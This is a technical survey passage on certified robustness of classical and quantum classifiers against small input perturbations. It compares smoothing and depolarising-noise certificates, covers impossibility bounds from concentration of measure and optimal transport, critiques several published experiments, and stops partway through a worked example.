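Images rarely have length 1, so the encoding divides each image by its length. The trace distance between two encoded states is the sine of the angle between the original lists. If a list of length ‖x‖ moves by a distance d, that sine is at most d/‖x‖. A certified trace distance of 0.4 therefore allows an image of length 5 to change by 2. Halving the image's brightness leaves its encoded state and scores unchanged but reduces its certified distance to 1.

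### A classical classifier with the same guarantee

For data without negative numbers, such as pixel brightness, a classical computer can reproduce the guarantee from amplitude encoding. It scales the image to length 1, draws pixel i with probability xᵢ², and gives only that pixel's position to a classifier. It repeats this with fresh draws to estimate the scores.

The total variation distance between the draws from two images is at most the trace distance between the encoded states, √(1 − (x · x′)²). For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the draw probabilities are (0.36, 0.64) and (0.64, 0.36), so the total variation distance is again 0.28. The half-margin rule then applies to any classifier of the drawn positions, including a neural network with unknown weights. Adding random labels also gives the class-count formula.

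A single pixel position carries little information about a photograph, so this classifier would usually be poor. A quantum classifier can do better with the same encoding because its measurements can respond to combinations of pixels. A quantum computer may therefore achieve larger margins for some tasks. That would be an advantage in classification, but the rule that turns margins into radii is the same for both classifiers.

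### Higher degrees need more copies

Du and colleagues find that the classical radius for the kernel perceptron shrinks as its degree grows, while the formula for the quantum radius does not include the degree. Their quantum theorem assumes that some circuit computes the same scores, but they do not give the encoding for each degree.

The degree comes back once one asks how such a circuit could work. A score is linear in the density matrix. Under amplitude encoding, the entries of that matrix are products xᵢxⱼ, so a single copy of the state can produce only scores of degree 2 in the data. One copy is enough for (xᵢ · x)² (where xᵢ is now a training example), since this is the probability that the state of x passes a test for the state of xᵢ. To get (xᵢ · x)²⁰, the circuit can test ten copies and accept only if all of them pass. In general, a score of degree 2n needs n copies in the same run.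 (Odd degrees need an extra trick, such as adding a constant to the data, because x and −x have the same encoded state.)

More copies make two inputs easier to tell apart. For pure states, the fidelity of n copies is the nth power of the fidelity of one copy, so a distance of τ between single copies becomes

τₙ = √(1 − (1 − τ²)ⁿ).

The certificate applies to the whole input of a run and therefore limits τₙ. For noise-free scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the guarantee for a single copy, and so for the data, is:

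| Copies per run | Degree | Distance between runs if τ = 0.1 | Half-margin radius for the data | Class-count radius for the data (K = 2, p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.264 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.185 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.31 | 0.131 | 0.085 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.059 | 0.038 |

Repeating runs to estimate a score does not have this effect, because each run still uses the same number of copies.

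For small changes, τₙ is about √n times τ. At degree 100, the quantum bound therefore limits a score's rate of change to √50, or about 7.1, while the steepest actual slope for a single training example is 6.1. Both grow as the square root of the degree, so a careful classical bound and the quantum bound shrink at the same rate. The two differ in the paper because the classical derivation includes a loose step and the quantum derivation leaves out the number of copies.

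The trained weights also disappear from the quantum formula, but they still affect the margin. The eigenvalues of a measurement operator cannot exceed 1, so a circuit can only use weights small enough to keep them within this limit. If the trained weights are too large, the designer has to scale them down, which shrinks the margin.

### A test with encoded images

Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023), in *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise*, tested the certificate in what they considered the most realistic setting, where an attacker changes classical data before a quantum computer encodes it. They simulated circuits with amplitude encoding and exact scores. The digit images had 16 × 16 pixels, which fit into eight qubits. They used the formula of Du and colleagues to calculate the average certified trace distance on the test data:

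| Task | Classes | Accuracy | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 2 | 100% | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.011 |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 91.2% | 0.062 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Digits 1 and 9 | 2 | 99.6% | 0.024 | 0.0015 | 0.0001 |
| Four digits | 4 | 90.4% | 0.010 | 0.0004 | below zero |
| All ten digits | 10 | 80.0% | 0.002 | below zero | below zero |

The averages can be negative because they include inputs where a wrong class is ahead. In attacks on the flower and medical data, noise sometimes helped, but mostly after accuracy had fallen to about 50% or less, and it did not help with four or ten digits. Winderl and colleagues conclude that more noise reduces both the certified distance and the accuracy under attack in practice.

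This seems to contradict the theorem, under which the radius for a given classifier grows with p. But the theorem assumes noise of known total strength that replaces the state of all the qubits. Such noise cannot change an exact prediction if the classes have equal shares. In a two-class photograph task, accuracy without an attack fell from 82.5% to 49% at p = 0.5. The simulated noise must have differed from the theorem's in kind or total strength, or the scores were too close together for the computer's precision. Winderl and colleagues define their noise for single qubits, so the circuit's structure can matter again.

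The conversion to image distances also has a problem. Winderl and colleagues repeat the reversed inequality between ℓ₂ and trace distance, then argue that the certificate covers attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, because this change never exceeds the ℓ₂ distance. But changing each of 256 pixels by 0.01 can move the image by an ℓ₂ distance of 0.16. For an image of length 1, the certified distance of 0.024 for two digits covers simultaneous changes to all 256 pixels only up to 0.0015 each.

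### Classifiers sold as black boxes

The published version describes a situation where independence from the model could be useful. A company sells quantum classifiers without revealing their circuits, and its clients want protection against attacks of different sizes. Du and colleagues argue that each client can add as much depolarising noise as it wants without knowing the circuit. Reconstructing the circuit from measurements would take far more resources, and may be impossible because the final measurement discards information.

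Buyers of a classical black box can also get a certificate by adding Gaussian noise to the input. Their disadvantage is that this noise can change the predictions, whereas depolarising noise with equal shares does not change exact predictions.

The quantum client gains nothing from adding depolarising noise, because the half-margin rule gives a larger certificate without it. The client may also be unable to add the right kind of noise from outside, since noise on the input does not reach any helper qubits inside the box.

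### Data that arrive as quantum states

The case for the certificate is strongest when the data are quantum from the start. Du and colleagues give as examples states from condensed-matter systems, communication networks, simulations and precision measurement. Such data need no encoding, so there is no scale to choose and no conversion to another distance. Trace distance is a natural measure of an attack on these data because it measures how well the best possible measurement could distinguish the altered state from the original.

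Nuradha, Goldfeld and Wilde (2023) point out in *Quantum Pufferfish Privacy* that privacy against every possible measurement may be too demanding when the parts of an entangled system are in different places. People at each site may only be able to measure their own part and exchange the results. Two states that are easy to tell apart with a joint measurement can be hard to tell apart this way. A classifier limited to local measurements could therefore be safe at a much larger trace distance than the half-margin rule certifies.

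The preprint describes the depolarising protocol as the only existing method with a provable bound for quantum data. The half-margin rule now covers the same data without added noise, and it does not require a quantum classifier. If a laboratory measures each state in a fixed way and passes the results to an ordinary neural network, the measurement and the network together still assign probabilities to labels through a set of measurement operators. The predicted label therefore stays the same for any perturbation smaller than half the margin in trace distance, whatever the network's weights are.

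## What the number of classes implies for every classifier

No rule can certify a distance for every classifier without using the scores, but it is possible to show that, for a given source of data, every classifier changes its label within a stated distance of most inputs. These upper bounds on robustness require assumptions about the data but no facts about the classifier, not even its scores.

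### Why random points lie close to a boundary

A point whose d coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lies about √d from the origin, which is 10 for 100 coordinates and 100 for 10,000. If a classifier labels each point by the sign of its first coordinate, a point's distance to the boundary is the absolute value of that coordinate. This distance is below 0.67 half the time and below 2 about 95% of the time, however many coordinates there are. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical point is therefore about 100 from the origin but less than 1 from the boundary. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

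A region with a curved boundary has at least as much probability just outside it as an equally probable region with a single flat boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a region has probability Φ(a), then the region together with all points within a distance t of it has probability at least Φ(a + t). A region with a single flat boundary reaches this minimum.

### Data from a smooth generator

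*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends this argument to images. It assumes that a smooth generator turns a Gaussian point with d coordinates, called a latent point, into an image. Many neural networks that produce artificial photographs work this way. In the simplest case, the generator has a Lipschitz constant L, so latent points a distance t apart become images at most Lt apart. L is a property of the data, so it is the same for every classifier.

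For K equally likely classes, the proof has three steps:

1. A classifier of images also divides the latent points into K classes. The points outside any one class have probability 1 − 1/K. Let a be the number for which Φ(a) equals this probability.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, these points and everything within t of them have probability at least Φ(a + t). So a share of at least Φ(a + t) − Φ(a) lies inside the class but within t of another one.
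3. Adding up the K classes shows that the share of images whose label changes within a distance Lt is at least K(Φ(a + t) − Φ(a)).

This gives the following minimum shares:

| Classes K | Label changes within 0.5L | Label changes within L | Distance that is enough for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 68% | 0.67L |
| 10 | 63% | 89% | 0.36L |
| 100 | 76% | 96% | 0.25L |
| 1,000 | 83% | 98% | 0.20L |

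(The paper also prints a simplified formula for K equal classes, but one of its terms contains the image distance where the proof requires the latent distance.)

Vulnerability rises with K because each class gets smaller. The most robust shape for a class is the region beyond a flat boundary. With two classes this boundary passes through the centre of the Gaussian, but with a thousand it is 3.09 from the centre. The density falls faster further out, so the points beyond a distant boundary lie closer to it. The effect is weak, since going from 10 to 1,000 classes reduces the distance in the last column by less than half. The much steeper loss in the class-count certificate comes from its minimum noisy score, not from this theorem.

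For two classes, the bound is exact if the generator stretches all distances equally and the boundary is flat in the latent space. With three or more classes, the regions cannot all have a single flat boundary, so no classifier reaches the bound. Classifiers with complicated boundaries are much less robust. Fawzi and colleagues consider two classes that alternate like chessboard squares with sides of length 1. In 100 dimensions, at least 99% of the points are within 0.05 of the other class, compared with 4% for a flat boundary.

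The altered image in the proof is one the generator could also have produced. An attacker who can use any image needs a change no larger than this, but not necessarily a much smaller one. Fawzi and colleagues show that if a classifier first replaces its input with the nearest image from the generator, its radius against unrestricted attacks is at least half its radius against attacks limited to the generator's images.

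They compared the bound with neural networks on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and on CIFAR-10. The generators had 100 latent coordinates. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images change label, as a fraction of the typical length of a latent point or an image:

| Images and network | Latent space: bound | Latent space: measured | Image space: bound | Measured, generated images only | Measured, any image |
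|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 0.016 | 0.0066 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet trained on attacks | 0.016 | 0.0036 | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

In the latent space, the bound is 2.4 to 5.3 times the measured distance. In image space, it is 12 to 17 times the measured distance for generated images and 26 to 500 times for unrestricted ones. Much of the extra gap may come from the estimate of the generator's smoothness, which Fawzi and colleagues consider conservative. The measured distances come from an attack, so the true distances may be even smaller. The networks of 2018 were therefore far from this limit, and something else must explain most of their fragility.

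### All images of a given size

In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) give equal weight to every possible image with n × n pixels instead of using a generator. For any class that contains at most half of these images, the share of its images that keep their label under every change to 2 + c·√h·n values is below 2e^(−2c²), where h is the number of colour channels. At most one class can contain more than half of all images, so the theorem covers every class except possibly one.

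With c = 1.63, the share is 1%. For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, changing about 630 of each image's 150,528 values is therefore enough to relabel 99% of the images in such a class. The proof treats two images as neighbours if they differ in one value, and applies an isoperimetric inequality to the resulting network.

Dai and Gifford prove that the bound is optimal up to a constant factor, using a classifier that checks whether the sum of all the values is above or below the midpoint. For black-and-white images with a million pixels, the number of white pixels has a mean of 500,000 and a standard deviation of 500, so half of the images are at least 337 changes from a tie. By the theorem, no classifier can make half of such a class withstand 835 changes. A better theorem could lower the 835, but not below 337, and both numbers grow in proportion to n.

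We can conclude little about photographs from these results, because nearly all possible images look like random static. Changes to a small number of pixels can also be easy to see. Dai and Gifford apply their theorem to a person who labels images and leaves the static unlabelled. Changing about n pixels, where n is the image's width in pixels, must then be enough to turn most of the labelled images into unlabelled ones. They compare this with line drawings, which carry meaning even though a line across an image takes up only about n pixels.

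### Errors that no classifier can avoid

Another approach starts from the examples. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) relies on the fact that if an attacker can make an example of class A and an example of class B indistinguishable, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong.

Suppose class A has examples at 0, 3, 10 and 20 on a line, class B has examples at 1.5, 11, 15 and 30, and an attacker can move each example by up to 1. The attacker can move both 0 and 1.5 to 0.75, where the classifier must give them the same label and so gets at least one wrong. The pair 1.5 and 3 and the pair 10 and 11 conflict in the same way. A single error on 1.5 can account for both conflicts that involve it, but the pair 10 and 11 requires another error. Every classifier therefore makes at least two errors on the eight examples under attack, and some classifier makes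 exactly two. Without an attack, a classifier can label all eight correctly.

Optimal transport studies how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here, matching an A with a B has a cost of 0 if they conflict and 1 if they do not. The best matching has an average cost of ½, so the lowest possible error is half of 1 − ½, or 25%. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that a simple matching algorithm can compute the optimal attack. The optimal transport bounds depend only on how the classes lie relative to each other, while earlier results derived vulnerability from the errors a classifier makes without an attack.

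The same reasoning works for continuous distributions. If two equally likely classes are Gaussian with means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the best classifier is 98% accurate. An attacker who can move every input by 1 can bring the means to −1 and 1, which limits every classifier to 84%. If the attacker can move every input by 2, the distributions can be made to coincide, and no classifier can do better than 50%.

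With more than two classes, counting pairs is not enough. Suppose three examples from three classes form an equilateral triangle, and the attacker can again move each by 1. If the sides are 1.7, the centre is 0.98 from each corner, so the attacker can move all three examples there. The scores at the centre add up to 1, so the scores guaranteed for the three correct labels average at most ⅓. If the sides are 1.9, the attacker can move any two examples to the same point, but not all three. A classifier can then guarantee each correct label a score of ½.

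By 2023, researchers had worked out these multiclass bounds for the error rate. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends them to other losses, including −ln of the correct class's score. If an attacker can make examples from K equally common classes indistinguishable, no classifier can guarantee the correct class a score above 1/K. The lowest possible error is then 1 − 1/K, and the lowest possible loss is ln K, which is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten.

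The exact calculation needs a condition for every group of examples that the attacker can bring together. For 200 handwritten digits from four classes, García Trillos and García Trillos included conditions only for pairs, or for pairs and triples. Leaving out larger groups keeps the bound valid but can weaken it, though it made little difference for small attacks. The bound applies only to the loss on those 200 images.

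### An estimated ceiling for CIFAR-10

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) estimate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10 if an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 2/255, or two brightness steps. They start from the Bayes error, which is the error that even the best possible classifier makes because some images fit more than one label. For example, a photograph of an animal's back may show a cat or a dog.

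One method estimates how densely each class fills the space of images by placing a smooth bump at every known image and adding up the bumps. It then blurs each class over the attacker's range. Inputs near a boundary between the blurred classes count fully toward the loss, and other inputs add only the remaining uncertainty about their label. The total loss is 32.51%.

Another bound depends on the number of classes, K. If no input with any uncertainty about its label can count as robust, the unavoidable error is at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error. A Bayes error of 5% then implies an unavoidable error of at least 10% for two classes and 5.6% for ten. This definition is very strict, because even an image that is a cat with 99% probability counts entirely as error.

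The best result in their comparison is 62.84%, from 2023. They consider only certificates that hold with certainty, which leaves out randomized smoothing. The 2026 result from Hu and colleagues is hard to compare because it uses ℓ₂ distance. Changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 moves an image by an ℓ₂ distance of 0.435, and their networks certify 55.8% of images at 0.42. That is below the ceiling, but it is a weak test because the networks were not designed for this kind of attack.

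The 67.49% figure may also not be a true ceiling, because density estimates are unreliable in 3,072 dimensions and the formula can give a positive unavoidable error when the true value is zero. Suppose one class is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the other from 1.25 to 2.25, and the attacker can move inputs by 0.1. A classifier with its boundary at 1.125 is correct on every input under every attack. But the formula in effect blurs the classes twice, which makes them overlap, and gives an unavoidable error of 0.6%. A certified accuracy above 67.49% would therefore not contradict any theorem.

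Some researchers argue that the classes in real datasets are well separated, which would make the Bayes error less of a problem. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, and that in one study people disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images.

### Data that occupy small regions

People recognise objects reliably despite small changes to an image, and many networks have useful certificates. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, explain how both can be consistent with the impossibility theorems. They prove that if a classifier is robust at ℓ₂ distance ε on nearly all inputs, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

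The robust inputs of a class lie at least ε inside its region, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.99 has less than a ten-trillionth of the volume of a ball of radius 1. Data spread evenly over the larger ball would almost never fall in the smaller one, so robust inputs can be common only if the data are concentrated away from the surface.

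Concentration does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because all the classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues show that one exists if each class has its own region and the regions barely overlap even when widened by 2ε.

Pal and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. The first class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, and the second is spread evenly over the rest. If the first class were spread evenly over its cap, more than 99.99% of it would lie within 0.01 of the edge in 100 dimensions. Instead, it is concentrated towards the centre so that every distance from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely, which puts only 10% of it within 0.01 of the edge. Almost none of the second class is near the edge, so a flat boundary gives an error of about 5% under attacks of size 0.01, even in very high dimensions.

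This does not contradict the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, since such data need not come from a smooth generator with many latent coordinates. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from such a generator. The proof by Pal and colleagues shows that a robust classifier exists but does not give a general way to find one.

### Quantum states in many dimensions

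Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, apply concentration of measure to pure states drawn evenly from all possible ones. Let D be the dimension of the state, μ the share of states that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and R the largest acceptable error under attack. The size ε of the attack then has to satisfy

ε² < (4/D)·ln(2 / (μ(1 − R))).

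Here ε is a distance between the circuits that prepare the original and altered states. For μ = 1% and R = 50%, the limit on ε is 0.15 for 10 qubits and 0.005 for 20.

As Du and colleagues point out, this does not contradict a certificate without D, because the certificate covers only inputs with a sufficient lead. The margins of random states show how this works. For a two-class classifier that reads one qubit, the typical margin shrinks as 1/√D:

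| Qubits | Median margin | Radius from the half-margin rule | Runs to find the label at 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 55 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 31,000 |
| 20 | 0.00066 | 0.00033 | 32 million |

The same rule applies in every row. The dimension affects the radius only through the scores, and a user who measured the scores would see that the margin is small.

The certificate can also reveal errors in the upper bounds. *Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2020) derives a limit on the distance between random states that shrinks as 1/D. For 20 qubits and two equal classes, it implies that a trace distance of about 0.000005 is enough to relabel half the states. This limit cannot be correct, because by the half-margin rule half of the states keep their label up to a distance of 0.00033. Liu and Wittek make a similar mistake when they convert their result from circuits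 to states. They conclude that checking a state for such small changes takes at least D⁴ copies, but one of their inequalities is reversed, and the corrected argument gives D².

Random states are also a poor model of real data. Liao and colleagues note that if each pixel of an image sets the state of one qubit, the encoded images make up a vanishing share of all states, so a theorem about random states does not apply to them. They adapt the argument of Fawzi and colleagues to images from a smooth generator and find an upper bound on robustness that falls only as 1/√n, where n is the number of qubits. This removes one reason to expect extreme fragility, but showing that a classifier is robust still requires its scores at each input, because an upper bound does not guarantee any robustness.

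## Using these certificates on real systems

A user can already certify many classifiers from their outputs alone, using randomized smoothing for ordinary networks and bounds computed from measured scores for quantum classifiers. Certificates that rely on quantum noise are much further from practical use. Most experiments with them run on simulators and report how often attacks fail rather than the size of the certified radii.

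### Experiments since 2020

The simulations by Winderl and colleagues are an exception, with an average certified trace distance of 0.024 for two digits. Two systems by Ngo, Jeter and colleagues (2026) combine Gaussian noise on the input with depolarising noise in the circuit. HYPER-Q (*Guaranteeing Privacy in Hybrid Quantum Learning through Theoretical Mechanisms*) classifies images, and R-QUPID (*QUPID*) detects faults and cyberattacks in power grids. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on a real device in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*.

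| Experiment | Data | Qubits | Run on | Certificates | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYPER-Q | Handwritten digits, clothing, postal digits | 5 to 10 | Simulator | Designed for ℓ₂ distances of 0.1 to 0.4; no certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack 5 to 17 points above the next-best method, on average |
| R-QUPID | Power-grid measurements in 6 classes | Four circuits of 5 | Simulator | No radii | 89–94% accuracy without noise or attack; 70–81% with noise and under attack |
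| Zhang and colleagues | Letters Q and T; 20-qubit quantum states | 20 | Superconducting chip | Score bound for 10 inputs per task | Attacks needed about 0.003 more than the bound, measured as 1 − F |

### HYPER-Q

HYPER-Q adds Gaussian noise to an image, passes it through ordinary trained layers and encodes the result in qubits. Depolarising noise of strength p then acts before the measurement. If the Gaussian noise alone gives differential privacy with parameters ε and δ, the depolarising noise keeps ε and lowers δ to

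δ′ = (1 − p)δ − p(e^ε − 1)/D,

or to zero if this is negative. D is the number of rows of the density matrix. The formula contains no trained weights, because the Gaussian noise acts on the image itself.

A designer can use this reduction to add less Gaussian noise. Suppose the attack size is 0.1, and the target is ε = 1 and δ′ = 0.00001. Without quantum noise, the Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 0.37. With quantum noise at p = 0.1, this falls to 0.20 for five qubits, but only to 0.30 for ten, because D is 32 times larger.

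The smoothing formula of Cohen and colleagues makes this step unnecessary. The whole system, including the quantum circuit, can serve as the base classifier. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.20, the formula certifies a radius of 0.26, while the privacy lemma certifies only the planned 0.1.

Ngo and colleagues also prove a bound that lowers ε and depends on the measurement only through the number of classes, if the classes cover equal shares of the space. But δ can rise steeply. With ten classes and p = 0.5, ε falls from 1 to 0.62 while δ rises from 0.00001 to 0.115. The top score then needs an extra lead of 0.33. By the paper's condition, δ stays at or below 0.00001 in this example only if p is at least 0.99998, which leaves almost no signal.

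A separate bound, on how far the noise can move the model's average output, does contain the trained weights.

In the tests, HYPER-Q worked best with p between 0.05 and 0.15. Its average lead under attack was 16.5 percentage points at ε = 0.25 and 5 to 6 points at larger ε. But on postal digits, Gaussian noise alone did better at every tested ε above 0.25, and on clothing, an ordinary network with Gaussian noise beat HYPER-Q throughout.

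These results provide little evidence about the certificate, because the guarantees were designed for ℓ₂ distances of at most 0.4. The strongest attacks changed each pixel by up to 0.05, which can add up to an ℓ₂ distance of 1.4 for a 28 × 28 image.

### R-QUPID

R-QUPID divides the grid measurements among four circuits and combines their outputs with ordinary layers. Its certificate holds only if the top score exceeds the runner-up's by a factor of e^(2mε), plus a term with δ, where m is the number of circuits. The paper calls this number K, but it is not the number of classes. For four circuits and ε = 1, the factor is 2,981.

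The guarantee also depends on the sensitivity of the input and on the smallest overlap between any two encoded inputs. A larger overlap would reduce the δ term. R-QUPID uses amplitude encoding, which can turn two inputs into perfectly distinguishable states, so the smallest overlap is zero and does not reduce the δ term.

A user can avoid the factor m because independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on four separate parts of an input is the same as Gaussian noise on the whole input. The ordinary smoothing certificate therefore applies, and it contains neither m nor the overlap.

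The quantum part of the guarantee has a more basic problem. The proof treats each circuit's output as a single random measurement result, but R-QUPID passes on expectation values, which are averages over many measurements. In an exact average, depolarising noise only multiplies the signal by 1 − p and adds a constant. The next trained layer can reverse both changes, so only the Gaussian noise protects the input. HYPER-Q's test network also has a trained layer after the measurement, so it has the same problem if that layer receives averages.

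### A test on quantum hardware

*Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits* (2022) had already examined attacks and defences for quantum classifiers. Zhang and colleagues added a quantitative test of a certificate, using 20 qubits of a 72-qubit chip. They altered only the input features the classifier was most sensitive to, because estimating every feature's effect takes many runs. They increased the change until the two classes tied, then compared the distance with the score bound ½(√y_A − √y_B)². The average gap between the two was 0.00325 for quantum states and 0.00296 for letters.

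The small gap is weaker evidence of tightness than it seems, because the distance is between two states of the output qubit, not between the 20-qubit inputs. A circuit can bring two states closer together but never move them further apart, so the inputs may differ by much more. For two classes, the score bound equals the smallest value of 1 − F at which an output qubit can go from the measured scores to a tie. The experiment therefore shows that the output qubit moved little more than the minimum distance needed to reach a tie, but not that an adversarial input exists that close to the original. The certificate is still valid.

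In the same experiment, the quantum classifier's robustness score was more than 64 times that of an ordinary network of similar size and accuracy. The score averages 1/(1 + e^S), where S is the rate at which an attack changes the logit, so it magnifies differences in S. If S did not vary between images, scores of 0.0089 and one sixty-fourth of that would correspond to rates of about 4.7 and 8.9, which differ by a factor of less than two.

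Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the device, which they model as depolarising. In that model, noise weakens the classifier's response to every change in the input but does not move the input at which the classes tie. A classifier whose output changes more slowly therefore does not necessarily have a larger radius.

### Which steps survive real noise

The class-count proof assumes that, with a known probability p, noise replaces the state of all the qubits with the completely mixed state. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* gives typical qubit error rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Even if every error had this effect, reaching p = 0.5 would take about 69 operations at the higher rate and 6,900 at the lower one. *QShield* (2026) also notes that noise-based quantum certificates need much stronger noise than the slight input noise it studies in hybrid networks.

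Real errors affect the steps of the proof differently:

- **The minimum score can disappear.** If a qubit falls from "one" to "zero" 30% of the time, the score of class 1 is multiplied by 0.7, so it can still be zero. No finite ε then bounds the ratio between two scores. Readout errors that only turn 1 into 0 have the same effect.
- **The limit on score changes survives.** Noise that acts in the same way on two inputs cannot increase their trace distance τ, so no score changes by more than τ. The proof loses only the helpful factor 1 − p.
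- **The privacy factor requires a reliable value of p.** If the true p is lower than the estimate, the assumed minimum score is too high and the calculated ε is too small.

The half-margin rule depends only on the limit on score changes, so it still holds, but adding an estimate of p can make it unsound. Suppose the noisy scores are 0.7 and 0.3, and the user believes p is 0.5 when it is actually 0.4. Dividing half the margin by 1 − p gives a radius of 0.40, but some classifiers with these scores reach a tie at 0.33. Leaving p out gives a radius of 0.20, which is safe for either value of p.

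Ngo and colleagues describe noise in physical devices as inherently dynamic and hard to control precisely. A certificate must therefore allow for the scores to change between measurement and use. If each score may drift by up to d, the half-margin radius falls by d.

Encoding needs separate care because different data require different gate settings, and the errors may depend on those settings. If they do, two prepared states can be further apart than the formula for ideal states predicts.

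### Results for other kinds of noise

HYPER-Q's analysis includes damping, where a qubit loses energy. If this happens with probability γ, the bound multiplies δ by 2√(1 − γ) − (1 − γ). The printed formula makes sense only if its symbol stands for the share retained, not the share lost. The factor is 0.997 for 10% damping and 0.914 for 50%, so damping adds little privacy according to this bound.

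Dephasing gives no extra privacy in the worst case, because it leaves the diagonal entries of the density matrix unchanged. Ngo and colleagues claim that dephasing with probability q multiplies δ by |1 − 2q| if the encoding puts all the information in the off-diagonal entries. The claim fails for several qubits. For example, three qubits in the state "plus" are perfectly distinguishable from three in the state "minus". Dephasing with q = 0.1 swaps each qubit between these states 10% of the time, but a majority vote still identifies the original state with 97.2% probability. The trace distance is therefore at least 0.944, while the claimed limit is 0.8. The circuit in their tests also encodes data in the diagonal entries, so it does not meet the claim's condition.

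The exact method covers any type of noise that the user can describe completely. Guan and Ying provide it in a program called VeriQR, which accepts depolarising noise, bit flips, phase flips and user-defined noise. The result applies to the noise as described, which may differ from the noise in the device. Guan and Ying therefore recommend the score bound when the model of the device is incomplete.

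### Circuits split between processors

Some circuits need more qubits than one processor has. *Adversarial Robustness in Distributed Quantum Machine Learning* (Kananian and Jacobsen, 2025) explains how to split such a circuit by cutting a wire. One processor measures the qubit, another prepares a fresh qubit in one of several states, and an ordinary computer combines the results with positive and negative weights.

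The original recipe has eight terms with weights of ½ or −½. Their absolute values add up to 4, and the number of runs grows with the square of this sum, so each cut multiplies the number of runs by 16. Limiting the sampling loss to 0.02 takes about 8,600 runs for an uncut circuit, about 138,000 with one cut, and about 2.2 million with two. Joint cutting methods need fewer runs, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of cuts.

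The freshly prepared qubits also give an attacker a new target. Kananian and Jacobsen (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Partitioned Quantum Classifiers*, show that altering these qubits can have the same effect as inserting a gate in the middle of the circuit. Altering a state before or after quantum teleportation to another processor has this effect too. A certificate for the original input does not cover either attack.

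Kananian and Jacobsen prove limits on how much several inserted gates can change the scores of a noise-free classifier. The half-margin argument also gives a simple limit. Everything after an inserted gate is a measurement of the state at that point, so a gate that moves every possible state by at most τ, including states entangled with other qubits, changes no score by more than τ. For several gates, the total change in a score is at most the sum of their individual limits.

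### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They are mainly concerned that users may mistake a guarantee about one kind of change for a guarantee about the whole system.

A certified label may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a random classifier that assigns the same class a probability of 0.75 at every input. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula certifies a radius of 0.34 everywhere, although the classifier does not use its input.

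An attacked input can also have a certificate. Attackers often stop just after crossing a decision boundary, so a small certified radius may be a sign of an attack, but Cullen and colleagues stress that this is only a rule of thumb. Publishing the radius can help an attacker, because it shows which nearby inputs are not worth trying. Cullen and colleagues recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

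Certificates are still useful for inputs that may have been attacked. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most 0.3, and the received input has a certified radius of 0.5. The original input lies within that radius, so it has the same label. The user cannot tell whether an attack took place, but knows that any attack did not change the label. This conclusion depends on the limit of 0.3, which the user cannot confirm from the received input.

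The distance may also be a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a black-and-white drawing by one pixel can switch 100 pixels between 0 and 1, an ℓ₂ distance of 10, without changing what the drawing shows. A radius of 2 is also hard to interpret without knowing the dataset, because all the other images could lie within it, or none of them.

Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They agree that it can improve security, but reply that people who overestimate it may neglect other safeguards. They also consider the objection that certificates are still meant for technical users, and that later work can prepare them for wider use. They reply that nontechnical users could misinterpret or overestimate a certificate without a clear explanation of its limits. These arguments concern how people interpret and use certificates, and a sound certificate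 remains correct even if people misuse it.

### A worked choice for two classifiers

An ordinary network sorts 32 × 32 colour photographs into ten classes. Its owner wants to allow for changes of two brightness steps in each of the 3,072 values, which is an ℓ₂ distance of 0.43 when values are scaled from 0 to 1. The owner first checks that the network still classifies images accurately with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, and retrains it on noisy images if necessary. The network then gives label A to 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies of one photograph.

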